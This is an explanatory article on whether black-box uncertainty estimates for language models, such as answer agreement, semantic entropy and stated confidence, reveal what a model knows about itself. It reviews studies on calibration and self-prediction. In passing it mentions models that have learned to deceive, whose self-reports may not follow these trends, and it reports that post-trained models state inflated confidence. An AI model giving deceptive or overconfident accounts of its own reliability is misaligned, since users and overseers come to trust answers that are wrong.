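# Do black-box uncertainty estimates show what a language model knows about itself?

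## What would it mean for a language model to know how uncertain it is?

Black-box uncertainty estimation methods estimate how likely a language model's answer is to be right using only the model's text, without its weights, internal activations or token probabilities. They suit anyone who uses a model through an interface that returns only text. A common method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Answers that agree tend to be right, but it is much less clear whether these scores show what a model knows about its own knowledge, as researchers often say they do.

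Suppose someone asks a model what day the RIAA, the American record industry's trade body, certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* Gold. The question comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. The reference answer is October 23, 2018. The person asks ten times, each time in a new conversation. Seven replies give the same date, three give other dates, and a tool that compares the replies reports "70% confident".

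The tool calculated its 70% confidence by counting matching dates. No single run of the model produced that number, and no run had access to the other nine replies. All ten replies may have given their dates in the same flat tone. If the seven matching replies had agreed on a wrong date, the tool would still have reported 70%. The figure describes a collection of answers, and showing that it reflects something the model knows requires a further argument.

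### Some terms

At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software draws one at random, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. At temperature 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities, so if "October" has a probability of 0.6, about six runs in ten will begin the date with October. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. The answer distribution is the share of runs that give each answer, measured over very many runs. For the album, it might be 70% October 23, 20% September 14 and 10% other dates. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of this distribution, since seven matching answers in ten are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 40% to about 90%.

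As a language model processes a question, each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. The list at a given layer and token is called a hidden state, and in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, it has 4,096 entries. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from those numbers. For example, they might collect hidden states from a few thousand questions, mark each of the model's answers right or wrong, and train the probe to predict the mark. Probes require access to hidden states, which black-box tools don't have.

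Post-training follows a language model's long first phase of training on next-token prediction. In one common form, human raters compare replies and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce the kind they prefer. Post-training can make the model's answers less varied, so that a model that gave October 23 in 70% of runs before it gives that date in 99% afterward, even though it has learned nothing new about the album.

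Researchers judge a confidence score in two ways. Calibration measures how well confidence matches the success rate, so 75% of the answers given 75% confidence should be right. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score can do perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. If a model is right 40% of the time, a tool that gives every answer 40% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, while a tool that gives 51% to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated. Psychologists make the same distinction in people, between metacognitive sensitivity and metacognitive calibration, as Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a review of research on how far models monitor their own processing.

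Wei and colleagues ran the album experiment on a larger scale, with 100 runs per question at temperature 1. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more often that answer was right, and for OpenAI's o1-preview the rate of repetition roughly matched the rate of correct answers. They also measured verbal confidence by asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage, and these percentages were consistently too high. Wei and colleagues present both tests as measures of whether models "know what they know", but the two tests gave different results for the same models, so at most one can accurately measure whatever the models know.

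### Four claims

"The model knows how uncertain it is" can mean at least four things, each stronger than the one before.

1. The number predicts correctness.
2. It carries information specific to this model, beyond how hard the question is.
3. The model itself can use or report that information.
4. The report comes from the internal state it describes.

A thermometer satisfies only the first claim, because a reading below freezing predicts ice on the road. It fails the others because another thermometer in the same place would predict ice equally well, the thermometer doesn't use its own reading, and the reading isn't about the thermometer.

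An external estimator, a separate model that judges the target model, can predict with some success whether the target will answer a question correctly. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained a predictor on top of sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, to forecast from the question alone whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The predictor had no access to Llama's activations, and its only information about Llama's answers was which ones were right on the training questions. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. Much of that performance comes from simple regularities. For example, a guesser has even odds on a question with two options, and Llama does better on some topics than on others.

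One might object that the predictor did have facts about Llama, namely its weak subjects. That is true, but they are the facts a teacher has from the gradebook. They concern the target model's past record, and they reveal nothing about its state when it meets this particular question. Seo and colleagues file them under the question and credit to the model only what a probe on Llama's hidden states adds. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the probe reached 0.89 against 0.83 for the question alone. When they rearranged the data so that the test topics never appeared in training, the figures fell to 0.70 and 0.58. So there was some information specific to the model, and the gap was wider once the topic shortcut had gone, but the impressive headline figure had mostly measured something else. (Subtracting one AUROC from another is a crude way to divide the credit. The name they give their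 measure begins with "Approximate".)

The second claim can hold without the third. Another model would spread its answers about the album differently, so the seven-in-ten count may well carry information about this model. But the model cannot consult the count, because it exists only in the tool. Similarly, an engineer might use a probe to detect strong doubt in a hidden state while the model writes a wrong date without hedging.

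A model can have the third without the fourth. Suppose a developer writes into the model's instructions that it has got 60% of past date questions wrong. Someone then asks how sure it is about the album's date, and it replies "40%". The figure is specific to the model, and the model can act on it, say by looking the date up. But the figure came from the prompt, and any other model given the same line could have repeated it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found something similar when they had models predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pushback. When the models had only a bare description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at +0.04. When they were shown their own record, the correlation rose to +0.19, but a separate model reading the same record reached +0.28.

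Most of that work is about how models behave, and the results on correctness need cautious interpretation. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation on their capability test was specific to a given model, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects. When so little of the variation is model-specific, a failure to find self-knowledge is weak evidence that models lack it.

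### Where the idea came from

Much of the current discussion goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The team, at the AI company Anthropic, eventually wanted to train honest models and reasoned that an honest model must first recognise what it does and does not know. They worked mainly with pretrained models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters that had not yet been post-trained.

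The researchers began with multiple-choice questions. The largest models' probabilities were well calibrated when the options were lettered and the models only had to answer with a letter. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced accuracy and worsened calibration, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. Choosing among listed options only requires judging which looks best. To test whether a model could judge a single answer on its own merits, the researchers turned to true-or-false questions, and then to the model's own answers.

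To measure P(True), the experimenter samples an answer from the model, then shows the model the question again with that answer as a proposal and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". This requires token probabilities, so it is not strictly a black-box method, though one can ask the same question in plain text. Without worked examples, the values clustered near 50% and were poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, they were reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were right far more often than the model's answers in general.

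Performance on short-answer tasks improved further when the model saw five of its own sampled answers before judging one. Those five answers are a small sample from the answer distribution, and the tool in the album case counts answers from the same distribution. Since seeing them helped, the model probably wasn't already using all the information they contain. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) later compared this kind of self-verification with simpler scores and found it worse on nearly every measure of calibration, while counting repeated answers did relatively well on unambiguous questions.

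Kadavath and colleagues point out that P(True) is also a judgement about the world. Whether George Washington was the first president is not a fact about the model, even if the model proposed that answer. They introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, to ask about the model itself. The model must give this probability before proposing an answer. To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each training question at temperature 1 and marked them. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the whole model, together with a small extra output called a value head, to predict the label from the question.

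This worked well on held-out trivia questions, with good calibration and an AUROC of 0.864 for the largest model. The table also gives that model's AUROC on other tasks, after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together. Neither version was trained on the grade-school maths problems.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
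| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing word in a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The version trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well by whether the model could answer them, but it did little better than chance on missing words. Outside trivia it was often poorly calibrated, mostly because it was underconfident. Yet P(IK) changed sensibly when the prompt included kinds of information that were absent from its training. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and it rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. On maths problems, good hints raised P(IK) and hints from a different problem lowered it.

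P(IK) may not meet the second claim, because the model might be learning how hard a question is in general. The team raised this possibility in a footnote and tested it with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but were trained on different mixtures of text. On the 650 test questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. In both cases, the model that answered correctly had the higher average, by about 0.06.

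In a second test, Kadavath and colleagues trained each model to predict the other's successes as well as its own. Model B predicted its own successes slightly better than model A did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the two predicted A's successes equally well (0.863). Kadavath and colleagues called these results mixed but encouraging, which seems fair. This early comparison of self-prediction with prediction by another model showed a small signal specific to the model and a much larger one that the two models shared.

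According to a second footnote, Owain Evans, another AI researcher, pointed out to the team that a model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks numbers at random. P(IK) is trained to predict the model's success rate, which can be high through luck alone. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a related task that better isolates the model's predictions about itself. The model is shown the correct answer and asked how likely its own answer would have been to match it, so it only has to predict its own behaviour. In the paper's worked example, all five sampled answers pick the same wrong option, so the model's accuracy is zero, but a tool that measures agreement would report 100%.

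The 2022 paper also tested the idea behind today's consistency-based estimators, that a model which knows an answer keeps repeating it, while a model which doesn't gives a different one each time. The team drew 200 answers per question and computed the entropy of the answer distribution, a measure of its spread. On trivia, low entropy was associated with correct answers. On programming problems, the measure worked less well as models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs. The team concluded that the spread of answers is not a robust measure of whether a model knows something.

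They also acknowledged limits to the study as a whole. Models post-trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, although raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. The experiments could not separate what is true from what people say, since pretraining teaches models to imitate people. The study also did not cover models that had learned to deceive, whose reports about themselves might not follow these trends.

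### How "self-knowledge" came to mean predicting correctness

Kadavath and colleagues listed calibration and self-knowledge as separate but overlapping parts of honesty. Self-knowledge included whether systems know what they know and whether they can predict their own behaviour and reasoning. They also connected the two by arguing that a model "must know something about what it knows" if its answers to questions like "do you know the answer to X?" are calibrated. This is right in a weak sense, because even a calibrated model that answers "40%" to every such question has its average right. But the argument does not show that the model knows whether it can answer a particular question, and a good judge of how hard questions are in general would pass the same test.

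*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) then used "self-knowledge" without these caveats, to mean a model's grasp of its own limits. It measured this by whether the model expressed uncertainty about unanswerable questions. Its dataset, SelfAware, contains 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones. On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-4 scored 75.47% and two human volunteers scored 84.93%. Seo and colleagues object that the labels do not depend on who is answering. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" counts as unanswerable for a small model, a large one and a person alike, so sorting the questions is a reading task. The objection seems decisive against calling this ability self-knowledge, though the test may still be useful. SelfAware cannot establish the second of the four claims, because its labels are the same for every model.

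By 2024 the narrow sense of "self-knowledge" was standard enough to be defined alongside the older one. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) first gives the philosophical meaning, an understanding of one's own experiences, thoughts, beliefs and desires, and then says that for language models the term centres on recognising what they know and what they don't. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists the 2022 calibration results under "other forms of self-knowledge", together with experiments on whether models have privileged access to their own behavioural tendencies, meaning information about themselves that an observer with the same inputs and outputs would lack.

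The term "self-knowledge" is now used for everything from the first claim almost to the fourth. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) observes that work treating confidence as self-knowledge implicitly assumes the model has privileged information about whether its answers are right. The paper's own experiments found little evidence that it does.

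## What do black-box uncertainty estimators measure?

In the album example, the 70% depended partly on the software used to identify which replies gave the same date. Every black-box estimator combines text from the target model with something from outside that model, and the main families differ in how much they take from each.

| Family | From the target model | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency-based | Several answers to one question | A rule or a second model that decides which answers match |
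| External | Usually one answer, plus a record of past answers | Marks on the past answers, and whatever the estimator already knows |
| Verbal confidence | A statement of how sure it is | The wording of the request, and sometimes a scale that turns words into numbers |

### Counting answers that match

The simplest consistency-based estimator measures the share of samples that give the most common answer. On a multiple-choice test, this only requires counting letters. Free text is harder because a program that compares strings would count "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" as different answers.

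Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed measuring the spread of meanings instead. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy is 0.94 if every string counts separately, but only 0.33 once the two Paris answers count as one. Their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps:

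1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that each follows from the other in the context of the question.
3. Work out the probability of each group, and compute the entropy of those probabilities.

The second step uses a separate model instead of the target model. Kuhn and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa-large, a much smaller language model, that classifies whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The software runs this classifier on each pair in both directions. "October 23, 2018" entails "October 2018", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a strict check that requires entailment in both directions puts the two answers in separate groups.

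In the original version, a group's probability is the sum of the probabilities that the target model assigned to the answers in it. That requires token probabilities, so the method isn't strictly black-box. A later version simply counts, so a group with seven of the ten answers has a probability of 0.7. Both versions appear in a 2024 *Nature* paper by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, which used ten samples per question, according to Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*. The formula is

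semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of samples in group c and the sum runs over all the groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Ten identical answers form one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0. Ten different answers give 2.30 nats, the most that ten samples can give.

Suppose seven of the ten replies about the album give October 23, two give September 14 and one gives a third date. The groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 nats, for a total score of 0.80. The two September replies contribute more than the seven October ones, so moving one or two replies between groups can change the score a lot. The table gives the score for the same ten replies under four groupings.

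| What the classifier does | Group sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Groups every date correctly | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| Splits the October 23 replies by date format | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |
| Merges September 14 with October 23 | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| Merges all three dates | 10 | 0 |

The target model's behaviour is identical in all four rows. Kuhn and colleagues checked how often such errors happen by labelling 300 generated answers by hand. The classifier was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversations about a passage. Ten samples need at least nine comparisons, so at 92.7% accuracy about half of all questions would have at least one error if errors were independent. The errors probably concentrate on awkward questions and so affect fewer questions than that.

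The order of the answers can also change the number of groups. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the software compares each new answer with one representative of each existing group. A lenient classifier might accept "October 2018" as a match for both October 23 and October 9. If "October 2018" comes first, both dates join its group, and two contradictory answers count as one. If October 23 comes first, "October 2018" joins its group and October 9 starts a new one.

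With few samples, the count tends to understate the spread. An answer that the model gives 10% of the time will be missing from ten samples in about 35% of cases, and a single sample always gives a count of zero. Ciosek and colleagues reached the same detection quality with 59% as many samples by estimating how much probability the unseen answers might have. But their best estimator also uses the probabilities of the sampled answers, which a text-only interface doesn't provide.

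### Degrees of similarity

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, pointed out that sameness of meaning is often a matter of degree, and that the classifier's judgements may be inconsistent. They gave every pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1 and calculated a score from all the similarities.

One of the similarity measures, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words that two answers share by the number of distinct words across both. It takes little computation but is sometimes badly wrong. "October 23, 2018" and "It was October 23, 2018" share three of five words, which gives 0.6. "It was October 23, 2018" and "It was October 24, 2018" share four of six, which gives 0.67, so the pair with conflicting dates scores higher than the pair with the same date. The other measures use the probabilities from an entailment classifier, which can detect that the dates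 conflict.

Lin and colleagues proposed several ways to turn the similarities into a score. The simplest is the average dissimilarity over all pairs. If the similarities for the album are all 0 or 1, 46 of the 100 ordered pairs disagree (including pairs of each answer with itself), so the score is 0.46. Another method treats the answers as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar answers. It estimates the number of distinct meanings from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from those links. For the album, the same similarities give an estimate of 3. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.33 meanings.

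Whether a score groups answers or uses their degrees of similarity can make a large difference. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and measured their similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They scored the same samples with standard semantic entropy, grouping answers whose similarity passed a threshold set separately for each dataset, and with a graded score, an entropy computed directly from the similarities. On a set of financial summaries, the grouped score had an AUROC of 0.49 and the graded score 0.75. On handwritten cheques, the figures were 0.50 and 0.77. So the samples contained information about which answers were wrong that was lost in the grouping. The datasets had only 171 and 154 examples, and the graded score did much worse with GPT-4.1-mini (0.47 and 0.58), so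 this doesn't show that graded measures are better in general.

Lin and colleagues also distinguished uncertainty about a question from confidence in a particular answer. The uncertainty for the album question is 0.80 nats whether the person received October 23 or the date that came up only once. A confidence score would differ between the two answers, for example 70% for the first and 10% for the second. They found that confidence scores predicted whether a given answer was right more reliably than uncertainty scores did. This matters because a user usually sees one answer and wants to know whether to trust it.

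### Checking longer text

A biography may contain twenty claims, some true and some false, so one score for the whole text isn't much use. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) scored each sentence separately. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, then sampled 20 more passages for each prompt and checked whether those supported each sentence of the original. In one version, scores run from 0 (full support) to 1 (no support), so a sentence that 15 of the 20 passages support and five do not gets 0.25.

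Despite its name, SelfCheckGPT mostly doesn't use the target model to check its own output. Manakul and colleagues tried five methods of comparison, including an entailment classifier, a question-answering system and a simple word-frequency model built from the samples. For the method that prompts a language model, they used GPT-3, the target model, in one test and ChatGPT in another. But even GPT-3 only had to judge whether a passage it was given supported a sentence, a reading task that a model could do well without knowing whether the sentence was true.

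Human annotators found some inaccuracy in 73% of the 1,908 sentences in the original passages. Random guessing scored 73 on a measure of how well a method finds inaccurate sentences, and GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 83. Manakul and colleagues report that SelfCheckGPT, which had no access to those probabilities, did considerably better than methods based on them.

### Learning from marked answers

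An external estimator takes a question, usually the target model's answer, and sometimes the target's name, and returns a probability that the answer is right. To build one, a developer collects the target's answers to many questions, marks them, and trains a separate model to predict the marks. Seo and colleagues trained one for Llama that used only the question.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) includes another example, APRICOT. This method groups similar questions and calculates how often the target model answers each group correctly. It then trains a second model to predict that success rate from the question and the target's text. If the target gets 60% of questions about music certifications right, the second model's estimate for a new question of that kind will start from about 60%.

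An estimator that receives the answer can also use its own knowledge. If it has learned when *Cry Pretty* went Gold, it can assign a low probability to a wrong date, whether the target model or a person wrote it. This helps it catch errors, but its predictions can be correct without depending on anything particular to the target model. If the estimator also receives the model's name, it can learn that one model is weaker at arithmetic than another, which is information about the target's past record.

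The families can overlap. Wang and Zhang describe one system that trains a network on the pattern of agreement among samples and another that compares the target's answer with a second model's. Even a weaker second model provided useful additional information.

### Asking the model

Verbal confidence counts as black-box because the model's reply is text, but it is a different kind of evidence from a count. A reply such as "I'm 90% sure it was October 23" includes a claim about the model's own answer, and something inside the model may or may not support that claim.

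Researchers can get a model to state its confidence in several ways. The simplest is to have it reason, answer and then give a number. In Verbalized Probability Distribution (VPD), the model gives several candidate answers and a "none of the above" option, with probabilities that add up to 1. It might give Paris 0.62, London 0.18, Berlin 0.05 and none of the above 0.15. Other methods convert phrases such as "I am not very sure" to numbers like 0.3, using a table that people wrote or a small set of labeled examples. Wang and Zhang caution that stated confidence may reflect a way of speaking that the model learned in training rather than what it knows.

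Hybrid methods combine the model's stated confidence with agreement among its samples. DiNCo, for example, corrects for stated confidences that cannot all be right. Suppose the model states 90% confidence in October 23 but also 80% confidence in September 14. In the simplest case, DiNCo divides 90 by the total of 170 to get 53%, then averages this with the 70% agreement among samples to get about 61%. SteerConf asks the question under several prompts that push the model to be more cautious or more confident. Its score is high when the model states high confidence and gives the same answer across these prompts.

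### How well the methods work

Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods on four models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. For free-text answers, they used 500 questions each from TriviaQA, CoQA and HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts). Methods that needed repeated sampling used five samples at temperature 1, and GPT-5.1 graded the answers. The table gives the range of AUROC within each family of methods, with each method's AUROC averaged over the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

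| Type of method | Number tested | AUROC, weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence, one run | 4 | 0.70–0.77 |
| Verbal confidence, five runs | the same 4 | 0.79–0.83 |
| Consistency-based | 11 | 0.76–0.78 |
| Comparing chains of reasoning | 2 | 0.70–0.76 |
| Several interacting agents | 2 | 0.72–0.79 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 0.78–0.83 |

The best methods were SteerConf (0.826), VPD over five runs (0.825), TopK over five runs (0.820) and DiNCo (0.817). All four combine what the model states with how its answers vary. TopK resembles VPD, but its stated probabilities needn't add up to 1. Using five runs raised the average score for every form of verbal confidence, so these results can't show that stated confidence is better than agreement. VPD scored 0.77 with a single run, close to the best consistency-based score. Wang and Zhang take this as a sign that models already contain useful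 uncertainty signals that a suitable prompt can draw out, but an ability to recognise hard questions could also explain it.

Semantic entropy, which had beaten comparable methods in the 2023 experiments by Kuhn and colleagues, came tenth of the 11 consistency-based methods at 0.76. SelfCheckGPT came first at 0.78, and all 11 methods scored within 0.03 of each other. The small number of samples may explain part of the gap between semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT. Five answers can form groups in only seven ways (all the same, four and one, and so on), so semantic entropy can take only seven values and many questions must get the same score. Graded scores can separate those questions.

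The averages also hide large differences between models. On TriviaQA, every consistency-based method scored above 0.81 for Qwen3-30B, while no single-run verbal method scored above 0.70. For GPT-5-mini, the verbal method VPD scored 0.83 in a single run, while the best consistency-based method scored 0.79. Some individual comparisons are also unreliable, because GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the CoQA questions correctly, leaving only about 25 wrong answers to rank.

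Calibration varied even more. When Qwen3-4B stated its confidence in the plainest way on HotpotQA, it was right about 26% of the time, and the average gap between its confidence and its success rate was 64 percentage points. VPD reduced the gap to 20 points. Semantic entropy is measured in nats, so researchers have to convert it into a probability before they can measure its calibration. Wang and Zhang set aside 50 questions from each dataset for this kind of adjustment, so a consistency-based score may look well calibrated partly because it was adjusted using answers already marked right or wrong.

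Wang and Zhang also tested methods on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw false answers. Semantic entropy's score fell to 0.69. T3, which has the model argue for each option before it states its confidence, reached 0.86. Wang and Zhang didn't test trained external estimators, so their results can't be used to rank all three families.

Other recent results for semantic entropy are mixed. Li and colleagues measured 0.66 to 0.78 on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Pawar and colleagues measured 0.48 to 0.62 for the standard version on GPT-5.4 across seven datasets, and the low end of that range is no better than guessing.

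### What the scores leave out

Suppose two models gave the same replies with the same probabilities to every possible prompt, but only one had an internal state that tracked how likely it was to be right. Every black-box estimator would give both models the same scores, including estimators based on verbal confidence, because both models would state their confidence in the same words. So even a score that predicts errors very well doesn't show whether a model represents its own uncertainty.

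Hidden states provide more information. In *When Answers Stray from Questions*, Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) compared probes on hidden states with SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy that needs ten samples. Their best probe needed only one pass through the model and did better than SINdex for all four models and on all four datasets. With Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, the probe scored 0.90 and SINdex scored 0.66. Some of that lead may come from the question, since the probe also used the hidden state at the end of the question, and Seo and colleagues showed how much a question alone can reveal.

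The probes lost their lead when Yao and colleagues trained them on general questions and tested them on biomedical questions from BioASQ. The best probe in this test scored between 0.72 and 0.78, depending on the model. SINdex, which needs no marked answers for training, scored between 0.73 and 0.81 and was ahead for each of the four models. The probes had picked up a signal in the hidden states that predicted errors, but on unfamiliar questions it was less useful than comparing ten answers.

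## Why does agreement among a model's samples predict whether it is right?

When developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token, they don't mark its answers right or wrong or ask how sure it is. So it is surprising that an answer that such a model gives in 70% of its samples should be right about 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pretraining produces this kind of calibration when a model can tell, before it writes anything, how its answers will be distributed. If they are right, how well agreement predicts correctness depends on something close to self-knowledge.

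### Confidence in a meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues use a function, B, that takes a question and a reply and returns the reply's meaning. It does the same job as the grouping step in semantic entropy. Semantic confidence is the probability of the most common meaning, and the 70% in the album example estimates it. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often its most common answer is right.

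B can be any way of sorting replies, and a model may be calibrated for one choice of B but not for another. In most of the non-maths experiments, B was a language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, which shortened each reply to its core answer and then judged which answers matched.

Calibration explains why agreement predicts correctness, as long as agreement varies from question to question. If a calibrated model has 90% semantic confidence on half of its questions and 50% on the rest, ranking its answers by agreement gives an AUROC of 0.74.

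### Why pretraining might produce calibration

The loss in pretraining is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct text. Suppose that on a group of questions a model has 70% semantic confidence but is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every text with the most common meaning by 6/7, and of every other text by 4/3, would lower its confidence to 60%. The loss would rise by 0.154 on the 60% of questions where the most common answer is right and fall by 0.288 on the other 40%, for an average fall of 0.023 per question. Lowering confidence from 70% to 50% instead would reduce the average loss by only 0.002.

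So a simple adjustment can lower a miscalibrated model's loss. It raises or lowers the probability of the most common meaning by an amount that depends only on the semantic confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if no such adjustment would lower the loss, the model is calibrated. The adjustments add no knowledge, so a model that knows very little about albums can still be calibrated on questions about them.

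The model can only make this improvement if it can distinguish the questions that need it. Suppose it is right 60% of the time on each half of a set of questions, but has 70% confidence on one half and 50% on the other. If it cannot distinguish the two halves, no single change to the odds of its most common answer will lower the overall loss, because any change that lowers the loss on one half raises it on the other.

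The model also has to predict early whether a reply will give its most common date, because it writes one token at a time. A reply about the album might begin with "October", "September" or "The". To give October 23 less often, the model must make "October" less likely as a first word and "September" more likely. If 70% of the replies that begin with "The" go on to give October 23, the probability of "The" can stay the same, but the model must adjust the probabilities when it reaches the month. At every step, it needs the probability that the finished reply will give its most common date, but it doesn't need information about which date is correct.

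The full argument has three links, and only the first has a complete proof.

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss | Proved for any B |
| Pretraining removes any such improvement that the model could easily learn | Assumed, with a proof of a related but weaker result |
| If a model can foresee its own answer distribution, the adjustments are easy to learn | Proved only that they are easy to represent |

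The last link is weaker than it may look. Nakkiran and colleagues show that a small circuit added to the model could make the adjustments if it received the running probabilities of the most common answer, but training might never produce that circuit. The assumption in the second link seems plausible because it requires only that training doesn't miss easy gains, not that the model is the best possible. That assumption also limits the theory to questions that resemble the training text, so the theory doesn't cover a question set built around common human misconceptions.

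### Tests on pretrained models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. The questions came from four datasets: TriviaQA, SimpleQA, grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and mostly competition-level maths problems (OpenMathInstruct-2). Each prompt included five worked examples to show the model whether to answer in a few words, in a sentence or, for maths, after reasoning step by step.

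Base models, which have had no post-training, were well calibrated in nearly every test where they answered directly. Answering in a sentence instead of a few words made little difference, as we would expect if calibration depends on meaning rather than wording. Model size also made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were calibrated. A small model can get most maths problems wrong and still be calibrated if its sampled answers to the same problem rarely agree.

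Base models were much less well calibrated when they reasoned before answering. On grade-school maths, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up far less than 100% of the samples, so the models were underconfident. The same kind of model was calibrated on the same problems when it had to answer at once. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that reasoning could break calibration, because a model that needs to work through a problem usually can't predict its final answer beforehand.

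They tested this idea more directly with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. They trained it to match the original model's probabilities for each answer, given only the question. For a model that reasons, the adapter had to give the final answer without reasoning first. This resembles the training for P(IK), except that nobody had to mark the answers. They then measured how far the adapter's answer distribution was from the original model's on 2,000 new GSM8K problems.

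They did this for five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three answer styles, giving 15 cases. The original model was well calibrated in the cases where the adapter came close to the original distribution. The gaps were large and calibration was poor when the models reasoned step by step, and when the smallest model answered in sentences. This fits the theory, but the evidence is limited. The reasoning cases account for most of the pattern, and Nakkiran and colleagues already knew that reasoning harmed calibration. The smallest model answering in sentences is a more independent test because it involved no reasoning, but it is only one case.

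### What post-training changes

The theory depends on the loss used in pretraining, so it gives no reason to expect calibration from a model trained to earn rewards. Suppose that on a group of questions a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and that the first is right for 60% of the questions and the second for the other 40%. With one point for each right answer, the model averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points per question, but it would average 0.60 if it always gave the first answer. Training with rewards therefore favours a model whose samples always agree but are right 60% of the time.

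Many of the post-trained models in the experiments were overconfident. The clearest comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version fine-tuned on example replies with the same type of loss as pretraining. The third version, further trained on pairs of better and worse replies, was much less well calibrated. In the abstract of the ICLR version, Nakkiran and colleagues say that instruction tuning in general breaks calibration, but the Mistral comparison suggests that the type of training loss matters.

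Post-trained models usually also answer in a chat format, which could affect calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of post-training from that of the chat format on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It measures confidence using the probabilities of the answer letters. When the whole answer is one letter, its probability is also the share of samples that would give it, so these results apply to agreement too. The table shows the average gap between confidence and success rate, in percentage points.

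| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 38 | 42 |
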